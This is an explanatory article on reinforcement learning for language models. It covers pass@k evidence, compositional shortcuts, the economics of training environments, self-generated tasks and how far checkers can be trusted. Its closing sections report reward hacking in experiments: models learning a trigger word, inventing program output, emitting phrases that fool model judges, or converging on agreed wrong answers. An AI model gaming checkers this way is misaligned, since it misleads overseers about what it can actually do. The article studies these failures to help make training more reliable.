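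Training greatly changed the results on some individual problems. Gemma failed one BoxNet problem in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it 749 times afterwards. On a CodeContests problem about switching on lamps, the Qwen model trained on both subjects went from no successes to 74. The same training made it fail a problem that required adding up the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model had solved that problem 375 times, but after training, every program the model wrote was too slow.

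Cheng and colleagues also counted the strategies Qwen used before and after training on mathematics. They collected 16 attempts from each version at each of 240 questions. Another language model described the strategy in each attempt and grouped similar strategies, without being shown which version had written the attempt. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

Even so, 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. One programming task was to find places where one pattern of letters occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 attempts used binary search, which is much faster because it halves the list at each step.

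That does not make these strategies new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. A second batch of 16 attempts from the base model would also have contained some strategies missing from the first.

The same doubt applies to pass@1024. If training raises the chance of using a good strategy from one in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model already had the strategy. If training makes another strategy rarer, pass@1024 can fall just as sharply on the problems that need it. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability between existing strategies can produce both effects. A rise or fall in pass@1024 is therefore weak evidence that the model has gained a new strategy or completely lost an old one.

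### Building new procedures from old parts

Researchers need to know exactly what a model saw in pre-training to tell a rare strategy from an absent one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) made this possible in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by using an artificial language of 20 letters. For example, a rule might allow b to expand into dff and dff to contract back into b. They pre-trained a small model on chains of such single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for contracting a long string to the correct single letter.

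The model could write only 256 tokens. A solution written one step at a time fitted within this limit on the easiest problems. It was one step too long at the next level, and each further level added another step, up to the fifth. The table shows how many of the 16 test problems at each level the model solved within 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning.

| Level | Solved before reinforcement learning |
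|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the first three levels. Branwen's chain of improvement depends on this kind of step.

The model did this by learning shortcuts that combine steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can contract bae directly to a. Pre-training had included no combined steps. They began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500, so a short run would not have shown them.

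Failed attempts helped the model choose good shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate only its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first, then stalled, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. Suppose a false shortcut appears in one of four successful attempts and three of four failed ones. Under imitation, the model learns the shortcut from the one success, whereas GRPO, which also uses the failures, makes the shortcut less likely on balance.

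The shortcuts also depended on pre-training, and they hardly appeared when the pre-training data contained few contractions in a row. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared a model that had learned shortcuts well with one whose data had the same overall share of contractions but fewer of them in sequence. The second model did much worse. The model needed to know each step and also have experience of carrying out several in a row before reinforcement learning could join them together.

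Yuan, Chen and colleagues had already argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that that experiment started from a large pre-trained model, which may already have been trained on similar combinations. Using the artificial language rules out this possibility.

A test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, gave a similar result. The model had to simplify logical circuits by removing one gate at a time, and the gates had made-up names so that it could not rely on what it already knew. After learning single steps from examples, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the token limit, but few longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning let it solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All these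 solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

Some of what the model learned was general. For example, "X or (Y xor Y)" is the same as X, because "Y xor Y" is always false. The model had never seen or needed this simplification in training, but applied it correctly in seven of the nine circuits where it came up.

The longer problems in both experiments were hard mainly because of the token limit, and a model with a higher limit could try to solve them one step at a time. The models learned a shorter way to do what they could already do in pieces. This is still useful because a model that needs fewer tokens for familiar steps can attempt longer problems. But neither experiment tested problems that need an idea with no parts in the pre-training data. The steep fall from 27 to 4 also suggests that one round of training only modestly extends the range of problems a model can solve.

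### Why the hardest problems lag

Hard problems produce few groups of answers that include both right and wrong ones, so they start with a weaker training signal. Training can then widen the gap between easy and hard problems. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) describes models for text and images that learned repeatedly from their own correct answers. Problems that a model always solved took up a growing share of the training data, while those it solved in one of four attempts gradually dropped out. The "Matthew effect" is named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more.

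Training can also make a rare correct solution to a problem even less likely. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that a group of attempts can easily miss such a solution. Suppose one correct method has a 20% chance and another 1%. A group of eight attempts will include the rarer method only 8% of the time. In most other groups with a success, training favors the common method, and the rare one loses probability even though it works. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that learning to solve some problems also makes correct solutions to others less likely.

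*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) traces the problem to pre-training, because networks tend to rely on what they learned first (primacy bias). The researchers tested this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, pre-trained on data in which some digits were much more common than others. Reinforcement learning then narrowed the range of images the network could classify within several attempts. The range did not narrow when the same network started from random weights, but this is not an option for a language model.

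They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different parts of the MATH collection for 512 steps. The table gives its pass@128 on three tests.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems barely improved the model's success on those problems, but it preserved or slightly widened the model's range on two of the three tests. Training on easy problems narrowed the range on all three.

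When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on the problems that the starting model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones. This helps reconcile ProRL's findings with those of Yue and colleagues. A model has little to forget on an unfamiliar task, so new successes account for most of the change in its score, but on mathematics problems that it mostly solves already, the losses can outweigh the gains.

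A problem that models learn slowly may still be learnable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a group of problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable because models sometimes solved them but hardly improved. Models did improve on these problems, at about a third of the normal rate. Combining the measurements in a different way also changed the size of the group from 74 problems to 228.

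Developers can counter this sharpening by giving rare successes more weight. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) adds a reward for correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce. The paper tests this on proofs in Lean, where a rare success is certain to be a valid proof rather than a lucky guess. The trained model became competitive with an earlier DeepSeek system for writing proofs.

### What small models can tell us about the largest ones

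The results conflict less when differences in training conditions are taken into account. Training mostly sharpens existing abilities when runs are short and the base model can already solve most of the test problems within a few hundred attempts. It can expand the range of problems a model can solve when the model starts with few successes, trains on suitable problems and already has the skills that a solution would combine. Longer training gives the model more time to learn to combine those skills, but also increases the risk of forgetting.

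The mix of problems matters because a strategy can be rare on each problem and still turn up often in training. Cheng and colleagues' runs used 512 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each, so 200 steps produced about 1.6 million attempts. Spread across 48,000 problems, that was only about 34 attempts at each one. A strategy with a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing per attempt would have about a 3% chance of appearing on any particular problem. It would appear about 1,600 times in training if it worked on all 48,000 problems, but probably never if it worked on only ten.

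These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The largest developers start from stronger models and can train them for much longer on more kinds of tasks. They rarely release their base models, so outside researchers cannot check what those models could already do in 1,024 attempts.

Large models should also need an occasional success, because that need follows from how the training works. They probably also need skills to build on. The measured limits are much less likely to apply to them, because a stronger base model has more skills to combine and will sometimes solve problems that a small one never does, which gives the same training more to build on.

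When a model goes through several training runs in a row, it may not matter much whether an ability was new or just very rare. If one run lets the model occasionally solve some harder problems, the next run can train on them, even if researchers would call the first gain sharpening. Progress stops when the model solves every available problem either reliably or almost never. The developer then has to find problems of intermediate difficulty, or give the model worked solutions from people or a stronger model.

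## Where harder problems come from

A set of problems becomes less useful as a model gets better at solving them, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. Developers may drop a problem well before its pass rate reaches 100%. Barber and Denain gathered views for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggestion was to discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

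The lower limit on pass rate depends on how many attempts a developer can run per problem. At a pass rate of 2.5%, a group of 64 attempts has an 80% chance of containing a success. At 70%, 94% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, so a lack of training signal can't explain the upper limit. Developers presumably set it because they expect the same computing power to improve the model more on harder problems.

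These limits allow a rough estimate of how quickly a collection of problems becomes too easy. Under the educational-testing formula for ability and difficulty, a model's success rate on a problem rises from 2.5% to 70% when its ability rises by about 4.5 units (one unit takes a model from 50% to 73%). If a developer's problems are spread evenly over the useful range, each one-unit gain pushes about 22% of them past the upper limit, and the developer needs new problems at the hard end.

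### Problems made by people

A mathematics problem for training needs only a question and an answer. A task that involves using software also needs the software, and developers call the whole package a training environment. The environment defines what the model can do, such as running code or clicking buttons, and how the software responds. Each task adds an instruction and a checker. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a copy of Excel, the task is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the checker compares the result with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can hold hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often holds just one.

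Their interviews and a report they cite from the analysts SemiAnalysis give these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex programming task | up to about $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A developer that wants to keep its competitors from buying the same material pays four to five times as much.

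The computing power used on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that each training run costs $480 per task, for 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. If developers use each task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Suppose one supplier charges $200 per task but half its tasks are faulty, and another charges $2,000 and all its tasks are sound. With compute included, a sound task costs $5,200 from the first supplier and $4,400 from the second. But this depends on the token price. A developer running its own model may pay far less than $15, and at a tenth of that price a sound task would cost $880 from the first supplier and $2,240 from the second.

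The industry grew quickly in 2026. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026) relays a report by The Information on Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors, researchers and other experts to produce training material and judge models' answers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from developers of large AI models, and about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on pay at the upper end. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

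Some suppliers are tiny. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has nine employees. According to Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, it has four leading American AI developers as customers and earns revenue at a mid-eight-figure annual rate, or around $50 million.

Developers still spend far more on computing power than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At typical task prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

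Money is one limit, but several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed also found it hard to make more tasks without letting quality slip. One founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Managers also have to make sure that contractors don't ask a language model to write the tasks. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

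### Whether progress depends on experts

If experts have to write every harder problem, models can improve no faster than experts can write them, and progress may slow once models surpass the experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued about this in August 2026 in Dwarkesh's *Ryan Greenblatt*.

Patel thinks most recent progress comes from expert-made data. He points to programming, where models have improved enormously and AI developers have bought large amounts of expert work. He doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 much better at programming without that work. He also cites as evidence the close to $2 billion that Google was reportedly paying for Mechanize.

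Greenblatt replied that undoing the last two doublings of expert-made data would not make a huge difference. In his view, environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI systems now do much of the building. He guessed that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, so compute would be the bigger driver of progress if spending were the measure. Patel compared data to oil, saying that oil makes up 1.5% of the economy but the economy would stop without it.

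The two claims are compatible, because undoing two doublings leaves a quarter of the data, while Patel imagined a developer with none. The first experts to write programming tasks might have been essential even if hiring four times as many now would add little. The effect of adding more experts matters more for the future of the training loop, and Greenblatt's position on that is plausible but untested. He proposed comparing two ways of training the same model, one with current methods and very few experts, the other with 2024 methods and a great many. He expected the first to do quite well.

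The Mechanize deal is weaker evidence for Patel than it seems. Mechanize builds simulated software projects for AI models to work on. It had about 35 staff at the time of the talks (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*), so the reported price came to more than $40 million per person. Zhidongxi's *Google reportedly recruiting an AI coding team* (2026) adds that Google would hire some of the staff and get a non-exclusive license to the technology. Google completed the deal by September, according to IT Home's *Google completes its talent acquisition of Mechanize* (2026). Such a high price for a small team fits Greenblatt's view that knowing how to build environments is scarcer than expert labor. Mercor's large payments to experts fit Patel's view better. Zhidongxi also lists Patel among Mechanize's investors, so he had a stake in the company whose price he was citing.

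They also disagreed about how closely training must resemble the real work. Patel doubted that a model could learn to run a chip factory without data from one. Greenblatt suspected that most training environments already differ considerably from real use, and that models make up much of the difference by applying what they have learned to new situations. If he is right, developers need varied problems at the right difficulty, and software can produce many of them.

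### Converting and varying existing problems

The history of software projects provides a large supply of problems. A project usually keeps a record of every change, so a developer can restore the version from just before someone fixed a bug and ask the model to fix it. The checker then runs the tests that failed before the repair, which must now pass, and others that already passed, which must still pass. The second group catches a model that fixes one thing by breaking another. Barber and Denain describe tasks of this kind as an early standard for programming environments. Newer ones also include the tools a programmer uses to discuss and plan the work.

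The record contains a limited number of repairs, and each is about as hard as the original bug. Inserting bugs into working code removes the first limit, because any program with good tests can yield many tasks. It also gives some control over difficulty. For example, a wrong sign in one function may be easy to find, while two small errors in functions in different files might cause a failure only when both functions run. Greenblatt suggested planting subtle bugs in the code that trains AI models and scoring a model on whether it identifies the correct bug. He thought developers might well be doing this already. However, such tasks teach a model to restore something that worked and give it little practice at deciding what to build.

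In mathematics, developers can convert problems from ordinary language into a formal one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, practised on formal statements that a model had translated automatically. A proof checker doesn't need a known solution, so the translated statement is enough. The translation doesn't even have to be accurate. Suppose the original problem is to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2". The new statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes, but the model can still practise by disproving it. Such errors waste effort if they produce too many trivial statements, but they don't cause the checker to accept bad proofs.

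AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. For example, if the target is a statement about all functions with some property, a variant might concern only polynomials, or ask only for the function's value at zero. The model may solve some of these variants even when it always fails at the target, and training on them can enable it to solve the target. This creates intermediate problems where they are needed, but each target requires a separate round of training.

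Both methods start from something a person wrote. Variants can provide easier problems that lead up to a hard one, but someone still has to supply the hard one.

### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do without that starting material. They argue that problems written by people might have little to teach a model that had surpassed human intelligence. In their system, one language model plays two roles: as the proposer it writes tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. Each task links a program, an input and an output. One round of a simple kind of task works like this:

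1. The software shows the model a few of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one.
2. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input. The program might add the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the input might be [1, 2, 3, 4].
3. Python runs the program. If it fails, the software discards the task. Otherwise the output, here 20, becomes the correct answer.
4. As solver, the model sees the program and the input and tries several times to work out the output. Python compares each answer with 20.
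5. Both roles earn rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights to improve at both.

In a second kind of task, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output, such as [2, 4]. In a third, it has to work out the program from examples of what the program does. Running the code supplies the answer key, so nobody has to write one.

The proposer's reward controls how difficult its tasks are. The reward is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight attempts, a task the solver gets right once gives a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right seven times gives 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest for tasks the solver rarely gets right.

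Chance explains why the two descriptions can agree. A very hard task usually produces no successes at all and so earns nothing. If *p* is the solver's true pass rate and *n* is the number of attempts, the proposer's average reward is

average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

| True pass rate | Average reward, 8 attempts | Average reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
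| 26% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The pass rate that earns the proposer the most reward is about 26% when the solver makes eight attempts at each task and about 6% when it makes 64. A developer can therefore push the proposer towards harder tasks by increasing the number of attempts. As the solver improves, the same task earns less reward, so the proposer has to make its tasks harder to keep its reward.

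Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests after practising only on programming tasks they had created themselves. Comparable models trained on expert-made programming problems gained 0.65 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues' system also beat earlier models trained directly from a base model on human-selected problems by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and programming. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

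The gains in mathematics show that the model learned more than how to answer its own kind of puzzle, but they do not show how long the process can continue. The starting models had already learned from a great deal of human-written text and code, so "zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, expected self-made tasks to stop getting harder once a model had exhausted what it knew. They had the proposer predict how many of the solver's attempts would succeed, and rewarded it according to

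reward = 1 − |actual success rate − predicted success rate|

If the model predicts that the solver will succeed in five of eight attempts and the solver succeeds in three, the model earns a reward of 0.75. This teaches the model to judge its own limits, but the formula alone gives it no reason to write hard tasks, because a trivial task with a correct prediction of eight successes earns the full reward.

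They also used a stronger model to help with tasks the solver could not complete. When the solver fails every attempt, the software may send the task to the stronger model, and is more likely to do so if the task seems unusually difficult and unfamiliar. The smaller model then learns from the solution. With less than 1.2% extra data, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen programming model improved its mathematics scores by an average of 53.8% from their starting level. Those are large relative gains for a small model, but the most advanced developers could not obtain them in the same way because they have no stronger model to use.

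### How self-made problems go wrong

A proposer can also write tasks that earn rewards without teaching anything. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better reward or a stricter choice of tasks would prevent this. They used a similar proposer and solver, and the solver predicted what a Python program would print.

Their filter, or "gate", ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. When they turned the gate off, any readable task entered training. They also varied the rewards. The solver earned either 1 for matching the program's actual output or the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either the actual output or the output the proposer claimed.

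They repeated the experiment in an artificial language with 15 operations, in which every program produces exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

| Gate | Solver rewarded for | Proposer judged by | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | about 14% | about 53% |
| On | Correct output | Actual output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Actual output | 67% | 63% |
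| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correct output | Actual output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correct output | Its own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Actual output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

Every version learned when the gate was on, even if neither role's reward used the actual output. With the gate off, every Python version ended up almost unable to do the task.

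Pu and colleagues found two causes. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, it learned to give the same answer every time. Sixteen identical wrong answers get the full reward, and equal scores provide no signal for changing the model. Within about 200 training steps, the model was earning nearly the full reward while getting almost nothing right. When the solver had to match the actual output, the problem was that the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run, for example because Python listed the items of a set in a different order. Reasoning couldn't reliably predict such outputs, so the rewards became noise.

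In the artificial language, which could not produce ambiguous tasks, a solver rewarded for correct outputs did not collapse without the filter. Filtering therefore mattered more than the reward in Python partly because Python allows tasks with no definite answer. The filter removes such tasks, but an environment can also prevent them from arising.

Pu and colleagues found that, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, a better-informed proposer, judged by actual outputs, led to collapse in fewer steps than one judged by its own claims. It wrote cleaner, clearer programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a single answer, right or wrong. In Python, both versions eventually finished below 1%. With the gate on, the better-informed proposer caused no problems.

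The filter also had to be strict. Pu and colleagues let through a growing share of the rejected programs, using the version in which neither reward depended on actual outputs. When they admitted 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate tests of the same skill didn't collapse until they admitted 40%, and an average over several kinds of test held up even longer, so a developer who watched only the test scores would notice the damage late.

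Gains can fade more gradually in loops without any outside check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, trained two Qwen mathematics models for several rounds on problems labelled with the models' own answers. By the third round, the average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger. Further rounds improved the scores little or lowered them. Yu and colleagues suggest that wrong labels built up and cancelled the benefit. These models reused existing problems and had no program to confirm the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how soon a system like Absolute Zero would level off.

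### Harder, or only different

A proposer rewarded for the solver's failures will make its tasks harder in some sense, but that may not be a useful sense. If the solver can follow a loop that repeats 10 times, the proposer can lower the solver's success rate by making the loop repeat 50 times, then 200. Each task would be new and have a suitable pass rate, but the solver would mostly be practising careful arithmetic.

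Asking for variety helps only up to a point. Yu and colleagues had several leading models write 1,000 questions each and measured how many distinct kinds of question each set contained, using the Vendi score, which is 1 when all the questions are essentially the same. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4's questions scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1, while a set of just 175 example tasks from an existing collection scored 20.0. When the researchers prompted a model with examples from across that set, the score rose to 29.1, so the model produced more variety than the examples contained but needed them to do so. The score does not measure difficulty, and the test did not involve repeated training, but the result suggests that a modest amount of outside material can keep a proposer from repeating a few familiar ideas.

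Even in Pu and colleagues' stable runs, the model stopped improving when the proposer could no longer come up with enough new problems. The checker was still working, and there was no shortage of possible Python programs.

One remedy is to reward the proposer for how much its problems improve the solver. Zhao and colleagues define their ideal reward as the expected improvement from training on a task, but they use the solver's success rate as a substitute that takes less computation. SOAR, a 2026 method, comes closer to the ideal. It starts from mathematics problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model writes practice problems meant to lead up to these, a second copy trains on them, and the first earns a reward if the second then does better on the hard problems. Writing ever longer arithmetic problems would earn nothing unless training on them helped with the hard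 problems.

Some of these problems may have been very hard for the model but not impossible, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would still fail 128 attempts in a row 28% of the time. Either way, ordinary training would have had almost no successes to work with.

Measuring usefulness directly takes much more computation. Absolute Zero can score a task with a few attempts. To score a batch of stepping stones, a developer has to train a copy of the model on them and then test it again. With 16 attempts at each of 100 hard problems, the test alone takes 1,600 attempts. The developer also needs hard problems that are worth solving, and the choice of problems determines what the proposer learns to teach. Chen and colleagues treat this choice as a separate obstacle in their survey of self-improving AI, because a better checker would not remove it.

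## How far checking can be trusted, and what cannot be checked

A checker has to mark the model's attempts, whether the problem comes from an expert, an old software project or the model itself. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so the checker's mistakes affect what the model learns. The checker can accept a wrong attempt (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the damage depends less on how common the errors are than on whether the model can learn to trigger them.

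### What a pass proves

The table ranks five kinds of checker, starting with the one that guarantees most.

| Checker | What a pass proves | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not say what its author meant |
| Program tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | The program may fail on other inputs |
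| Matching a known answer | The final answer equals the stored one | The reasoning or the stored answer may be wrong, or the checker may miss that two answers are equivalent |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | The model often gives this answer | The model may often make the same mistake |
| Another model's judgement | The judge approved the text | The judge may be mistaken or respond to irrelevant wording |

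This order is not a ranking by error rate. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that matching programs accept are right, according to Gupta and Joshi. These programs more often err by rejecting right answers, 7% to 14% of them in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such rejections are a particular problem with stronger models.

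Program tests accept wrong work more often. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems from Chen and colleagues. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, scores fell by as much as 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests.

A proof checker is very reliable at checking proofs of a formal statement, but the statement can misrepresent the original problem. In Lean, 0 − 1 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A translation that overlooks these rules can change the problem without causing an error message. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems, many of them versions of the same problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a computer could confirm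 the fault in 398 cases. One problem had contradictory conditions, so any conclusion followed from them.

The software around the proof checker can also fail. At least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that let a command report success when Lean had not verified the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

A faulty translation can still give a model useful practice, but anyone who wants the original result has to check the statement. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within about a day by confirming four things:

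1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, some of them written by outside groups in other programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first check required people to understand the mathematics, and they had to read a short statement, not 17 million lines. A developer who translates thousands of problems automatically can't give each one the same attention.

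Model judges offer the weakest guarantee. In one mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi report, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges can even approve an answer that is just a colon. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Nine leading models together were only about as informative as two independent votes.

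### How a small error rate becomes a large one

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at some hard problems are correct, and the checker accepts all of these but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts the 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about a third of the rewarded attempts are correct.

In general, if *p* is the model's pass rate and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts,

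share of rewarded attempts that are correct = p / (p + f(1 − p))

| True pass rate | Rewarded attempts that are correct, if the checker accepts 2% of wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The share of accepted answers that are correct falls as problems get harder, even if the checker stays equally accurate. The checker may also become less accurate, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a judge without access to the right answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

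A model can still learn when most rewards go to wrong attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed checkers that make random mistakes. In the example with a 1% pass rate, a correct attempt in a large group gets an advantage of about +5.7 under GRPO. Wrong attempts average −0.06 because the checker rejects 98% of them, so training still favours correct work.

Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on a single number:

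J = share of right attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

Here *J* is 0.98. The model improves when *J* is above zero, though more slowly as *J* gets smaller. It learns nothing when *J* is zero and gets worse when *J* is negative. Experiments with a small Qwen model writing Python programs matched this prediction.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that random errors did little harm. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 simple programming problems and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's final score was within one point of the 89% it reached without errors. Scores varied between training runs, so the true drop could have been nearly three points. With 40% reversed, the score dropped substantially.

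### Why training finds the checker's mistakes

Random checking mistakes do limited harm because no method of answering reliably triggers them. Suppose instead that the 2% of wrong attempts that pass all use the same trick, and that it always works. Each one then gets the same advantage of +5.7 as a correct attempt, and they outnumber correct attempts two to one. Training makes the trick more common in the next groups. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because the algorithm rewards the trick and a correct solution equally.

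A trick can also be easier to learn than the task, because the same trick may work on every problem, while each problem needs its own solution. Once every attempt uses the trick, they all score 1, and there are no differences in score left to learn from.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker accepted every right answer, plus any attempt that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Its pass rate levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like Python code followed by an invented output, and its pass rate fell to 0.6%.

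The harm therefore depended on what else the model did when it used the word. A developer could not have predicted the harm from the initial error rate, which can be very low in a run that later collapses. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not learn it.

False rejections usually do less damage, because the model can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

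They also tried using a perfect checker for some of the steps. When they used it every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick. If accurate checking is expensive, a developer may not be able to afford it that often.

Model judges have weaknesses that nobody planted. In one run reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Retraining the judge on the exploited phrases prevented these collapses, but a new search found other phrases that worked.

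### Rewarding agreement

A model can mark its own answers by majority vote, without an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model attempt each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that gave it.

At first, this works better than the accuracy of the votes suggests. In a similar experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, most of the other answers are usually wrong too, and they correctly score zero because they differ from it.

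When trained on two collections of problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model did about as well on new tests as one trained with the true answers. On a third, harder collection of about 17,000 problems, it improved equally fast at first, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the true answers kept improving slowly.

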